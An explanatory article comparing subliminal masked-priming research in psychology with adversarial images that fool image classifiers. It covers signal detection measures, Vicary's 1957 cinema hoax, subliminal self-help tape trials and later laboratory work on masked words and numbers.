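# Adversarial images and subliminal priming: what two kinds of hidden influence on perception can do

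## What masked priming and adversarial images are

Masked priming and adversarial images can both be used to study whether something a person does not notice, or takes for noise, can influence what that person sees or does. In masked priming, a method from psychology, the experimenter flashes a word, number or picture so briefly, between other patterns, that most people cannot say what it was, and then measures whether it changed their response to what came next. Adversarial images come from machine learning, where an algorithm makes small changes to a photograph until an image-recognition program gives a wrong answer, such as "truck" for a photograph of a bear.

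Subliminal priming became famous through a 1957 claim about hidden advertisements in a cinema, and psychologists have run and disputed experiments on it ever since. Adversarial images are newer, and research on them extended to people when Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed subjects adversarial photographs for less than a tenth of a second. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give a reason to compare the two. A network can generate adversarial images automatically and aim them at a chosen effect, so even a weak influence on each viewer could add up across a large population. Priming researchers have studied weak influences of roughly this kind for decades.

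### One trial of a masked priming experiment

*Number processing outside awareness* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) tested students in Tübingen on the number task, which is the easiest version to follow. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of a dark screen for 420 milliseconds (ms) to fix the person's gaze. Seven random letters then appeared for 67 ms, a number for 42 ms, seven more random letters for 67 ms, and a second number for 200 ms. The letters and numbers took 376 ms in total. The person pressed one button if the second number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller, as quickly as possible.

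The number that flashes by is the prime, and the number people respond to is the target. The strings of letters are masks. Backward masking means showing a pattern, here the second string, right after a brief stimulus.

All the numbers were 1, 4, 6 or 9. On half of the trials, the prime and target were congruent, meaning that both were on the same side of 5 and required the same button. The other trials were incongruent, so the prime and target required different buttons. People tend to respond faster on congruent trials, and the difference in response time is called the congruency effect. In *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020) ran almost the same task and found average response times of 445 ms on congruent trials and 457 ms on incongruent ones, a congruency effect of 12 ms. Many laboratories have found such effects with many kinds of stimulus,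 according to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*. There is little doubt that the effects exist, but researchers disagree about what they reveal about awareness.

Most people could read a number shown for 42 ms if the second string of letters didn't follow it, because the visual system keeps working on an image after it leaves the screen. The mask interferes with that later work. Vision researchers divide the work into a feedforward sweep, in which a first wave of signals runs from the eye through one visual area of the brain after another, and recurrent processing, in which signals also travel back to earlier areas and sideways within each area. In *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, VanRullen (2008) argued that the first wave may be enough for a crude judgement. People can tell in less than 150 ms whether a scene contains an animal, and their earliest responses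 are almost unchanged when a mask appears about 30 ms after the scene. He also argued that awareness of the scene may take considerably longer and probably requires feedback.

Brain recordings are mostly consistent with this account. In the primate studies that *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness* reviews, masks generally spared the early response of the primary visual cortex and suppressed its activity from about 100 ms onwards. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, looked for the same pattern in people. They showed photographs of 24 everyday objects, each followed by a mask after either 17 ms or 600 ms, and trained a classifier to identify the object from the brain's electrical activity. The classifier did about equally well in both conditions for roughly the first 100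 ms, then did better with the late mask until 560 ms.

How masking works is still disputed. *Beyond core object recognition* discusses the feedback account alongside one based on inhibition between neighbouring circuits and an older proposal by Breitmeyer and Ganz. The older proposal needs no feedback, because the signal from the mask travels through a fast channel and disrupts the signal from the earlier image, which is still in a slow one. All three accounts allow some analysis of the prime before the mask interferes. A mask alone does not make an image invisible. With the 17 ms mask, the participants of Xie and colleagues still picked the right object out of two on about 79 percent of test trials, compared with 88 percent with the late mask. Whether a prime goes unnoticed depends on its duration, its contrast and the mask, so the experimenter has to check.

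### Direct and indirect measures, and d′

The time people take to respond to the target is an indirect measure of the prime, because it can show an effect of the prime without people being asked about it. For a direct measure, the experimenter asks about the prime itself. Zerweck and colleagues did this in a second round of trials with the same sequence of images. They told participants that a prime was there and had them judge, without time pressure, whether it was larger or smaller than 5. Participants had to press a button even if they had seen nothing. They were right on 54.1 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

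A prime is subliminal if the person does not consciously perceive it, and supraliminal if it is visible. Researchers usually infer that a prime was subliminal when performance on a direct measure is at or near chance. Percent correct is an awkward basis for this inference because it reflects people's answering habits as well as what they see. For example, someone who answers "larger" on 95 percent of trials with a large prime and 90 percent of trials with a small one scores only 52.5 percent, although the prime clearly makes some difference to the answers.

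Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from habit. It assumes that each trial gives the person some amount of internal evidence that the prime was large. The amount varies from trial to trial, but it is higher on average when the prime really was large. Plotted over many trials, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for large primes and one for small. The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. The person answers "larger" whenever the evidence passes some cut-off. If the hit rate is the share of large primes that draw the answer "larger", and the false-alarm rate is the share of small primes that draw the same answer, then

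d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The person with a strong habit of saying "larger" has a d′ of 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36.

An unbiased person puts the cut-off halfway between the two curves, at a distance of d′/2 from each centre. The chance of landing on the correct side is then the same for both kinds of prime, which gives the conversion to accuracy:

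accuracy = Φ(d′/2).

A d′ of 0.25 therefore means an accuracy of Φ(0.125), or 55 percent. The person who habitually said "larger" would have scored 57 percent with the same d′ of 0.36 but no bias. Close to chance, d′ is about five times the difference between the accuracy and one half, an approximation that Meyen and colleagues use. An accuracy of 54 percent gives 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, and the exact value is 0.201.

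*Space-Valence Priming with Subliminal and Supraliminal Words* reports an experiment in which forty participants judged whether prime and target words matched. With masked primes, their sensitivity (d′) was −0.10 for words about spatial position and 0.19 for words with a pleasant or unpleasant meaning, and neither value differed reliably from zero. Without masks, the values were 2.34 and 2.82. For unbiased judges, these values would correspond to 48, 54, 88 and 92 percent correct.

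The formula applies when people judge one stimulus at a time, even if they are choosing between "cat" and "dog" for a single picture. Some adversarial experiments show two pictures side by side and have people pick one. Two pictures provide more evidence than one, so the same sensitivity produces a higher score, Φ(d′/√2) under the usual assumptions. With a d′ of 0.25, the score is 57 percent instead of 55. That difference is small, but many of the effects at issue are no larger.

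### How an adversarial image comes about

An image-recognition network takes in the colour values of every pixel and puts out a probability for each class it can recognise, such as cat, dog or truck. A small change to one colour value changes the probabilities slightly. Since the network is a mathematical function, a computer can work out for all the values at once whether raising or lowering each one would make a chosen class more probable. It moves every value a small step in the right direction, recalculates, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the resulting pattern of changes is an adversarial perturbation.

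The procedure needs a limit, or it would simply paint over the photograph. For an original picture x and a chosen class t, the task is to find the altered picture x′ that

minimizes −log P(t | x′), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

P(t | x′) is the probability the network gives to class t, so making its negative logarithm small makes the probability large. Machine-learning papers call t the target class, which is unrelated to the target in a priming trial. The limit ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any colour value in a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. With an ε of 2, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the size that Veerabadran and colleagues used in most of their experiments, holds 196,608 such values. Many small changes that push the network's output in the same direction can together change its answer.

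The definition does not require the perturbation to be invisible, as Elsayed and colleagues stress. They call an image adversarial if it leads to a mistake, and they treat the label people give the unaltered photograph as correct. Most of their perturbations had an ε of 32, which was large enough for people to notice on a computer screen but too small to change what they saw in the picture when they had time to look.

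Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so any effect on people has to come from transfer, which is when a perturbation optimized on one system also affects another. Transfer between machines is well established. A perturbation that changes one network's answer often changes the answer of another network with a different design or different training data. Transfer works better when the perturbation is optimized on several networks together. A perturbation made for a single network can exploit peculiarities that no other network shares, but those peculiarities help little if it has to raise the probability of the target class in many networks at once. The optimization then tends to produce changes that most of the networks respond to.

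Elsayed and colleagues optimized the images on ten networks, then tested them on two networks not used in the optimization. The attacks succeeded between 57 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the kind of image. When the researchers turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them, the networks' answers changed for fewer than 1.5 percent of images. The amount of added noise was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the gap. The researchers also perturbed a photograph of a cat using fewer and fewer networks, and the result looked less and less like a dog. This is a single picture, offered as an intuition, but it suggests why optimizing on many networks might matter for human viewers too.

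Some experiments limit the perturbation by an ℓ2 budget instead of ε. This caps the perturbation's total size, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so a few large changes can use as much of the budget as many small ones. For example, changing every value in a picture by 2 uses the same budget as changing one value in a hundred by 20. Some experiments also use robust networks, which are trained on adversarial images so that small perturbations change their outputs less.

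### Three meanings of "hidden"

Masked primes and adversarial perturbations both attract the word "hidden", which can refer to quite different situations.

"Hidden" can mean that the person does not see the stimulus. Researchers claim this about masked primes, and the way to test the claim is with a direct measure.

"Hidden" can also mean that the person sees the stimulus but not its content. A viewer may notice that a photograph looks grainy and blame poor image quality, unaware that the grain makes a network more likely to label it "cat". In a well-known example, a perturbation changes a network's label for a panda to "gibbon", and Elsayed and colleagues remark that people find no meaningful structure in the perturbation even when it is magnified. To test for this kind of concealment, experimenters would have to ask viewers what the change stands for, not just whether they can detect it.

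A person may also see and understand the stimulus without knowing that it affected their response. A shopper can read a brand name on a poster and later choose that brand without connecting the two. Veerabadran and colleagues point to a long line of priming research on influences that people cannot trace to their cause. Researchers usually test for awareness of the influence by asking people afterwards what they think affected them.

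People normally don't notice the influence of a stimulus they can't see, but they can also miss the influence of one they can see. A poster that affects a shopper without the shopper noticing the effect is still not subliminal if the poster itself is visible. Adversarial perturbations can be visible or invisible. One with an ε of 2 may escape detection, while one with an ε of 32 is plain to see, and people may fail to recognize the content of either. Masks also serve different purposes in the two kinds of experiment. In the number task, the mask conceals the prime. Elsayed and colleagues showed a mask after the photograph that people had to classify, which limited the time for processing the photograph but did not make it subliminal.

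## The 1957 cinema claim and subliminal advertising

On 12 September 1957 a market researcher named James Vicary told reporters in New York that he had raised a cinema's sales with messages too brief for anyone to see. Messaris (2013), in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, retells the story from a history by Charles Acland, which Messaris considers the most carefully documented account. Vicary said he had installed a tachistoscope, a device for projecting very short flashes, in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Every five seconds during the film, it flashed "eat popcorn" or "drink Coca-Cola" on the screen for 1/3,000 of a second. The test ran for six weeks and reached 45,699 people. By the end, according to Vicary, sales of Coca-Cola had risen by 18.1 percent and popcorn by 57.5 percent.

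The prime in the Tübingen number task lasted more than a hundred times as long as one of these flashes. A two-hour film with a flash every five seconds would contain 1,440 of them, and together they would last less than half a second.

Vicary never published the study. His announcement did not name the cinema, but a trade paper soon identified it. According to Rogers (1992), Vicary said the details were part of a patent application and had to stay secret, but he assured the press that the test had used "sound statistical controls". In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, pressed him for his data and a description of his procedures but got neither, according to Pratkanis (1992) in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*. One of the most detailed accounts available to researchers appeared in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for schoolchildren.

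Even if the figures are accurate, they are hard to interpret. The *Wall Street Journal* report that Fairleigh Dickinson University reprints compared them with the cinema's "usual sales", but nobody outside Vicary's company learned which weeks that meant. Saegert, in *Advertising, Subliminal*, points out that the published account mentions no audience that went without the messages. Nor does it mention earlier sales under matching conditions, such as the same season, weather, time of day and kind of audience. A hot spell or a different crowd could have raised Coca-Cola sales without the messages. Acland suspects that the number of viewers was a "wild estimate". It works out to almost 1,100 people a day for 42 days.

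### What Vicary conceded

Vicary backed away from the claim in a 1962 interview with the trade magazine *Advertising Age*. Later writers disagree about how much he admitted. The social psychologist Pratkanis writes that Vicary admitted to fabricating the study to win customers for a failing business. Reason (2000) also treats the interview as an admission of a hoax. According to the BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?*, he confessed only that he had not done enough research to go public.

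In the words these writers quote from the interview, Vicary admitted to less than a "fabrication". He called the technique a "gimmick" and said that "we hadn't done any research, except what was needed for filing for a patent". He said he had a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful", which the company should not have used for promotion. Psych Web's *Subliminal Perception*, an online psychology text, prints the sentence about a fabrication in quotation marks as if Vicary had spoken it, but it is Pratkanis's paraphrase.

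Accounts of what the cinema's manager said conflict, so his testimony doesn't settle whether Vicary ran a test. According to the BBC, he told a trade paper that the experiment had made no difference to sales, which implies that Vicary had run some kind of test. Rogers, who went back to people from the cinema, reported that the manager denied any such test had taken place.

Vicary may have invented the whole test, or he may have run a small trial and exaggerated it. His statement that he had too little data to be meaningful is consistent with both possibilities. It is not consistent with six weeks of sales to more than 45,000 people, so in either case he was withdrawing the claim that had made him famous.

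### Testing the idea in public

In early 1958 Vicary was still trying to get his process onto television. On 13 January his firm, the Subliminal Projection Company, demonstrated it in Washington to members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. According to Motion Picture Daily (1958), the film carried the words "Eat popcorn" every five seconds, and later "fight polio". Each flash lasted a twentieth of a second, 150 times as long as the flashes Vicary had described for Fort Lee. No observer saw the words, presumably because they were faint. Senator Charles Potter said afterwards that he thought he wanted a hot dog, according to *Eat Popcorn* in First Things.

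A month later, some 300 broadcasters and advertising people in San Francisco watched a half-hour demonstration with a hidden message for Coca-Cola, then answered written questions. Television Digest (1958) printed the results. When asked to guess the product, the viewers most often named Chrysler and Wrigley's gum, and nobody named Coca-Cola. Thirty-two people said they were thirsty, but 52 felt anxious and 74 felt like walking. No second audience saw the same film without the message, so there is no way to tell whether 32 is more than would have been thirsty anyway.

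During a popular Sunday-night programme in 1958, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed the message "Phone Now" 352 times. Its effect could be measured by counting calls. Pratkanis reports that telephone use did not rise and nobody called the station. The broadcaster then asked viewers to guess the message and received close to 500 letters, none with the correct answer. Almost half of the writers said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the programme.

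In the terms used for masked priming, the phone calls were an indirect measure of the message and the guesses were a rough direct one. Neither showed any sign that viewers had registered the words. Open guessing is less sensitive than a forced choice, since a viewer who had partly registered the word "phone" might still have written down something else. Newspaper coverage probably prompted the reports of hunger and thirst. Viewers had heard about the popcorn, and Pratkanis concludes that they guessed the message was about food or drink and reported feelings to match.

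Pratkanis also describes an independently supervised test, which Vicary agreed to after Henry Link, the president of a research firm called the Psychological Corporation, challenged him. Purchases of Coca-Cola and popcorn did not change. In late 1957, Vicary had already told Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) that the messages could reach only psychologically receptive viewers, so he could always attribute a lack of response to an unreceptive audience.

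The BBC tried again decades later, after researchers had reported from laboratory experiments that hidden brand names could sway thirsty people's choice of drink. It gave 98 volunteers crisps to make them thirsty and split them into two groups that watched the same three-minute clip from a television drama. In one group's version, the word "Lipton" flashed for 10 ms every five seconds. Everyone then chose between Lipton Iced Tea and mineral water, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly.

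This test was weak, and the BBC listed the small sample among the possible reasons for the result. If half of each group would have picked the tea anyway, the groups' choices would have had to differ by about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. An 18 percent increase in the number of people choosing tea, the size of Vicary's claim for Coca-Cola, would have raised the share from 50 to 59 percent and could easily have gone undetected. The public tests make it unlikely that a few hidden words can send a crowd to the telephone or the snack counter, but they were too crude to detect a small influence.

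### Key's ice cubes and the Judas Priest trial

Public interest revived in the 1970s with the books of Wilson Bryan Key. In *Subliminal Seduction* (1973) and later books, he claimed that advertisers hid sexual words and images in the photographs in print advertisements. His best-known example is a Gilbey's gin advertisement showing a glass of ice. A reader who traces the reflections on three of the ice cubes can make out the letters S, E and X. Key warned that subliminal manipulation might prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, Brannon and Brock hold him more responsible than any other writer for the spread of public belief in it.

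Key's evidence included a study in which more than a thousand people looked at the gin advertisement and 62 percent reported feeling "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous". Pratkanis asks what people would have reported without the letters. Key had no group that saw the picture without them, so the feelings could have come from the gin, the photograph or the question.

Unlike Vicary's flashes, the ice cubes are in plain view, but most people miss the word in them, much as they miss the content of the grain in an adversarial photograph. Nobody has shown that the advertiser put the letters there on purpose.

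Other researchers did compare advertisements with and without hidden material, but reviewers interpret the results differently. Messaris finds weak evidence that both brief flashes and camouflaged images have an effect, but notes that nobody had tested whether a hidden message works better than the same message in plain view, which an advertiser would need to know before hiding one. Saegert, who is more sceptical, reports that no study claiming an effect in an advertising-like setting had been successfully replicated, and that one widely cited claim from 1970 was retracted after its author failed to reproduce it. A 1996 meta-analysis of such studies by Charles Trappey found that the hidden messages explained a negligible part of the differences in people's responses. A negligible average effect is compatible with the weak positive results Messaris describes, but it suggests that hidden messages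 are of little use to advertisers.

In the summer of 1990, a Nevada court heard a lawsuit that the families of Ray Belknap and James Vance had brought against the rock band Judas Priest and its record company, CBS Records. The two young men had attempted suicide in 1985 after listening to the album *Stained Class*, and both had died, Vance some years later. The plaintiffs claimed that a subliminal command in one of the songs, "Do it", had driven the men to attempt suicide. Key advised the plaintiffs' side to hire an audio engineer to search the recordings.

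The judge found that the band was not responsible for the deaths. An engineer can establish whether a sound on a record resembles two words, but testing whether it can make a listener do anything requires giving the message to some people and not to others, then comparing what they do. At the time, two research groups in California and Washington were running such comparisons with a commercial product.

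### Self-help tapes with swapped labels

Pratkanis estimated that by 1990 companies were selling more than $50 million worth of subliminal self-help tapes a year. A typical tape played classical music and, according to its manufacturer, spoken sentences too faint to hear. Pratkanis, Jay Eskenazi and Anthony Greenwald tested two kinds in Santa Cruz. One was supposed to raise self-esteem with sentences such as "I have high self-worth and high self-esteem," and the other was supposed to improve memory. They repeated the study twice with different tapes, and Greenwald, Spangenberg, Pratkanis and Eskenazi published the work in 1991 as *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*. In a double-blind test, neither the participants nor the people who deal with them know who is getting which treatment.

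For the Santa Cruz study, the researchers used posters and newspaper advertisements to recruit volunteers who were interested in such tapes and probably resembled the people who bought them. Each volunteer took three tests of self-esteem and three of memory, then received a tape at random. Half of the tapes were mislabeled, so some people took home a memory tape marked as a self-esteem tape, and others the reverse. The volunteers listened every day for five weeks, the period the manufacturer recommended, and the researchers tried to contact them about once a week to encourage them. Only a handful dropped out. The rest retook the tests and said whether they thought the tape had worked.

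Swapping the labels let the researchers separate the effect of the hidden sentences from the effect of expectation. If the sentences worked, memory scores should have risen among people who had heard the memory tape, whatever its label. If expectation was at work, any change should have depended on the label.

The hidden sentences had no effect on test scores for self-esteem or memory, but the tapes' labels affected what people believed. People whose tape carried a memory label tended to think they now remembered things better, even if the tape had been made for self-esteem. According to Psych Web, more than a third of the participants had this illusion of improvement. The researchers called it an illusory placebo effect because it came from expectation and did not show up in the test scores.

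This is much stronger evidence than the public demonstrations. The volunteers wanted the tapes to work and used them as directed, and the pooled data from all three studies could have revealed quite small effects, according to Pratkanis. He was one of the researchers, so he is not neutral, but other groups reached the same result. In one study, 270 Los Angeles police recruits listened for 24 weeks to music with or without hidden messages about the law or marksmanship, and the messages improved neither. In another, overweight people who used weight-loss tapes for five weeks lost no more weight than a control group. Pratkanis counts nine studies, including his own three, and none found the promised benefit.

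These studies tested products as sold, with faint speech under music, so they don't rule out every effect of every hidden stimulus. Pratkanis accepts that there is considerable evidence for subliminal perception, meaning that people can register something they report not noticing. He denies that there is good evidence for subliminal persuasion, which would have to change people's motives or behaviour. A reply to Pratkanis published by the Center for Inquiry (1999) argued that even persuasion might be less far-fetched than sceptics supposed.

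The tape studies also show why asking people whether they have felt a hidden influence is a poor way to test for one. The Canadian viewers reported hunger after a message about telephones, and the tape users reported better memories after a tape about self-esteem. In both cases, people reported what they had been led to expect.

### Why the bans outlasted the evidence

Broadcasters banned subliminal advertising within months of Vicary's press conference. The three big American television networks had barred it by the time of the Washington demonstration, and the National Association of Broadcasters prohibited it in June 1958, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*. Pratkanis says the FCC investigated and warned that stations could lose their licences for using it. In Congress, Representative Wright of Texas proposed a fine of up to $5,000, 30 days in prison or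 both for each offence. Britain and Australia also introduced bans. The British ban dates from the panic of 1957, according to the BBC, and was still in force when the BBC ran its own test.

In late 1973, a 60-second television commercial for a family game showed the words "Get It" on single frames at four points, as The Analog Age describes. At the standard film speed of 24 frames per second, each frame lasted about 42 ms, as long as the masked prime in the Tübingen experiment. The words appeared among the commercial's ordinary pictures, without a mask, and viewers noticed them and complained. The FCC returned to the subject in January 1974, declaring that subliminal techniques were contrary to the public interest.

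By then Vicary had withdrawn his claim, and no advertiser had shown that the method worked. The bans survived partly because they took no income from broadcasters, so nobody had much reason to campaign for repeal. The Straight Dope suggests that the advertising industry felt free to denounce a technique that did not seem to work, and that doing so helped repair its image after Vance Packard's 1957 book *The Hidden Persuaders*.

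The bans also had a justification that did not depend on the technique working. Wright called subliminal advertising an invasion of privacy. Saegert suspects that people hate the idea of being made to act without the experience of choosing, and don't ask whether it is possible. Someone who holds this view can consistently want to forbid even attempts that would fail. The European Union's AI Act, passed decades later, also prohibits certain subliminal techniques.

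Most of the public never learned that the evidence had been discredited. In surveys that Pratkanis cites, 41 percent of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising in 1958 and 81 percent had by the early 1980s. More than two thirds of those who had heard of it believed it sold products. In 1984 a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on "Subliminal Communication Technology". According to Fairleigh Dickinson University's *A Congressional Matter*, the supposed advances that alarmed the subcommittee's members were speculation.

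### A claim without data

If Vicary had handed over the cinema's sales records, the Advertising Research Foundation could have checked within days which weeks he had compared and how many people had bought tickets. Without the records, critics could only run their own tests. A new test can make an old claim look unlikely but never quite refute it, because the claimant can blame the failure on differences in the film, audience or flashes. Vicary took five years to withdraw his claim. He said there were hardly any data, which an outsider with the records could have discovered at the start.

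Meanwhile, people had kept repeating the figures. Rogers thinks the decimals in 57.5 and 18.1 percent helped make them sound true. The *Wall Street Journal* misreported the popcorn figure as 57.7 percent, and the BBC wrongly attributed the larger increase to Coca-Cola. Some thirty years after the press conference, Pratkanis asked a manufacturer of self-help tapes for evidence that the tapes worked, and the man cited the popcorn study.

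Vicary's study produced no usable data, so the hoax doesn't show whether hidden stimuli have any effect. The evidence against subliminal persuasion comes from experiments such as the tape studies, while laboratory work independent of Vicary's supports smaller and briefer effects.

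## Masked words in the laboratory

Anthony Greenwald was one of the researchers who found that subliminal self-help tapes improved neither memory nor self-esteem. He also produced some of the best evidence that masked words can influence people. These findings are compatible because the tapes were supposed to change people over weeks of listening, while the masked words affected a keypress about half a second later.

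Much of this research goes back to experiments that the psychologist Anthony Marcel published in 1983. In one of them, participants did a lexical decision task, deciding as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word such as "nurse" faster if they have just read a related word, such as "doctor". Marcel showed the first word to one eye and a masking pattern to the other. Beforehand, he had shortened the gap between word and mask until each person could judge whether a word had appeared no more than 60 percent of the time. According to Orchard's thesis, which examines the experiment in detail, related words sped up responses by 62 ms when people could see them and by 56 ms when the mask hid them.

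Surprisingly, hidden words worked almost as well as visible ones, but attempts to repeat the result were only partly successful. A group led by Carol Fowler found an effect of 29 ms when two seconds separated the prime from the target, but none when the gap was a fifth of a second. If the influence of a hidden word fades with time, the shorter gap should have produced the larger effect. In another group's experiment, people reading the target words aloud responded more slowly after related primes.

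Fowler's group also found a flaw in another of Marcel's experiments. He had asked people which of two visible words was closer in meaning to a hidden one, and they chose correctly even when they could not tell whether a hidden word was there. Fowler's group reproduced this result twice. They then ran the test without any hidden words, asking people only which of the two visible words "had more words like it". People still tended to pick the words that had counted as correct, so Marcel's participants could have done well by guessing.

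Greenwald's own early results were also hard to repeat. In *Unconscious processing of dichoptically masked words*, Greenwald, Klinger and Liu (1989) had 20 students judge whether words such as "comedy" or "malaria" meant something good or bad. A masked prime with a good, bad or neutral meaning appeared to one eye half a second before each target word. Responses took 725 ms on average when prime and target agreed and 799 ms when they conflicted. This 74 ms difference was larger than the 56 ms found with visible primes. Three attempts to repeat the experiment gave inconsistent results, but two other experiments with a different masking procedure did find priming.

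### Forcing a fast response

Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, acknowledged that many researchers had unpublished failed replications, and proposed a method to produce the effect reliably. Most priming experiments let people respond in their own time and measure how long they take. In the new method, people had to respond within a "response window", which initially ran from 383 to 517 ms after the target appeared. Even people trying to be quick usually need 550 to 650 ms, so participants made many mistakes. The researchers could then measure whether the prime had pushed them towards one answer or the other.

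Participants classified words as pleasant or unpleasant, or first names as male or female. The prime appeared for 17, 33 or 50 ms between two strings of consonants. The researchers expressed the prime's influence as d′, counting a "male" answer as a hit after a male prime and as a false alarm after a female one.

They also measured how well each person could see the primes, then plotted priming against visibility and fitted a line. The line's height at zero visibility estimates how much priming would occur in someone who could not see the primes at all. This estimate was reliably above zero for all three durations. Two of the published estimates are 0.44 and 0.27, which mean that an unbiased person would give the answer matching the prime on about 59 and 55 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent if the prime had no influence. Critics questioned whether the method can establish that the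 priming was unconscious, and Greenwald and Draine (1998) defended it in *Distinguishing Unconscious From Conscious Cognition*.

The influence of the masked words was very brief. When the target appeared 67 ms after the start of the prime, priming was strong, but it dropped to low levels once the interval exceeded about 100 ms. Visible primes of the same duration still had a strong effect after 400 ms. After a trial on which a visible prime had conflicted with the target, the next visible prime had less influence, as if people had learned to trust it less. The influence of a masked prime did not depend on whether the previous one had been helpful or misleading.

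Greenwald and colleagues explained both findings by supposing that the mask stops information about the prime from reaching working memory, the store that keeps information available for use, so the word's meaning is activated only briefly. The effect's short life could also explain why earlier researchers had such trouble finding it, since nearly all of them had left more than 250 ms between prime and target. But it makes the early successes harder to explain, because a masked word should have had little influence after half a second, as in the 1989 experiment, and even less after two seconds, as in Fowler's. Those experiments used a different kind of masking, with the word and the pattern shown to different eyes, which may have left more of the word intact. Some of the early effects may also have been flukes.

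### Masked numbers and brain activity

In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues introduced the task that the Tübingen researchers later used, in which people compare numbers with 5. Dehaene's team found a congruency effect, according to *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* by Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet. The study was also the first of its kind to use brain imaging, which showed that the hidden numbers produced activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement.

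Researchers can detect this activity by comparing electrical signals from the two sides of the head. Before someone presses a button with the right hand, activity increases over the left motor cortex, and the reverse happens for the left hand. The difference between the two sides, called the lateralized readiness potential, shows which hand the brain is preparing to move. *Effects of visually masked numbers and lines on brain activity* describes earlier findings that a masked prime causes a small early shift in this signal. If the prime and target require different hands, the shift is towards the wrong hand, so the brain has begun to prepare the prime's movement before the target affects the response.

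A later review, *The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2002), reported that masked priming also reduced activity in the fusiform gyrus, which is involved in recognising written words, and in the intraparietal sulcus, which is involved in handling quantities. Dehaene concluded that a whole chain of processing, from a word's shape to its meaning to the response, can run without awareness.

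The activity in the motor cortex is good evidence that masked numbers can affect the preparation of a response, but it doesn't show how. A masked 1 might prepare a press of the "smaller" button because the brain has compared 1 with 5, or because the participant has already pressed that button dozens of times on seeing a 1.

### Meaning or a practised response?

According to the semantic explanation, people unconsciously process the meaning of the prime. The stimulus–response explanation is that practice links the sight of a particular number or word to a particular button, so the prime triggers that response regardless of its meaning. Dehaene's group had used the same numbers as primes and targets, so both explanations fit their results.

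In 2001, Markus Damian used primes that participants never had to respond to, and the congruency effect disappeared. He concluded that participants in the earlier experiments had learned to connect each stimulus directly with a button.

In 2000, Abrams and Greenwald showed that a learned connection could override a word's meaning. Their participants repeatedly classified visible words, including "smut" and "bile", as unpleasant. The researchers then used "smile", which combines the start of "smut" with the end of "bile", as a masked prime. It acted as an unpleasant word, though it should have had the opposite effect if people had processed the meaning of the whole word. Masked words that shared no parts with the earlier targets produced no priming.

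These results suggested that masked priming had little to do with meaning, but Lionel Naccache and Dehaene found in 2001 that numbers could act as primes even if they had never appeared as targets. Participants had never responded to those numbers during the experiment, so they couldn't have learned which button went with them. Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues, a group that included researchers from both sides, confirmed this in *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*, using two-digit numbers that participants compared with 55. Their results partly supported both sides, because the context of the task also produced paradoxical effects that the size of the numbers did not explain.

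Wilfried Kunde and colleagues offered a different explanation for the priming by new numbers. Someone who is told to compare the numbers from 1 to 9 with 5 can prepare a response to each number in advance, including those that never appear. Kunde's group called these prepared responses "action triggers". If they are right, a masked 3 can activate the "smaller" response without any processing of its size during the trial. As evidence, Kunde, Kiesel and Hoffmann (2005) pointed out that number primes had no effect when they fell outside the range people expected, or when they appeared as digits while people expected number words, or the reverse. Other researchers disputed the finding about format, because primes in an unexpected format did affect responses when the masks consisted of hash symbols instead of letters.

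Action triggers are plausible for nine digits but much less so for a large category such as animals, since nobody can prepare a response to every animal. They also can't easily explain priming in lexical decision, where "doctor" and "butter" are both words and so call for the same response, but only "doctor" speeds up the recognition of "nurse". If masked primes still work in these cases, people must be processing some of their meaning. Individual experiments had conflicting results, so Van den Bussche and colleagues pooled them.

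### The 2009 meta-analysis

Van den Bussche and colleagues searched for studies from 1983 to 2006 and found 54 that met their criteria, eight of them unpublished, with 156 experimental conditions in total. They ran separate analyses for tasks in which people sorted targets into categories, such as larger or smaller than 5, and tasks in which people recognised words or read them aloud. They left out studies that used a response window, so the 1996 experiments did not contribute to the averages.

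For each condition, they divided the average priming effect by the standard deviation of the effect across participants:

effect size = mean difference in response time / standard deviation of that difference.

The average effect size was 0.80 for the categorization tasks (95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.00) and 0.47 for word recognition and reading aloud (0.36 to 0.59). If the effects follow a bell curve, about 79 percent of participants would respond faster on congruent trials in the categorization tasks, and about 68 percent in word recognition and reading aloud.

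An effect size of 0.80 can reflect a small change in behaviour. For example, an average effect of 12 ms would have this effect size if the standard deviation between people were 15 ms. Researchers keep this variation low by having each person respond hundreds of times. The average categorization condition had only 20 participants but 485 trials.

The size of the effect also depended on the stimuli. In the categorization tasks, the averages were as follows.

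| Conditions | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Primes that also appeared as targets | 1.08 |
| Primes that never appeared as targets | 0.57 |
| Small categories, such as numbers or months | 1.09 |
| Large categories, such as animals | 0.38 |
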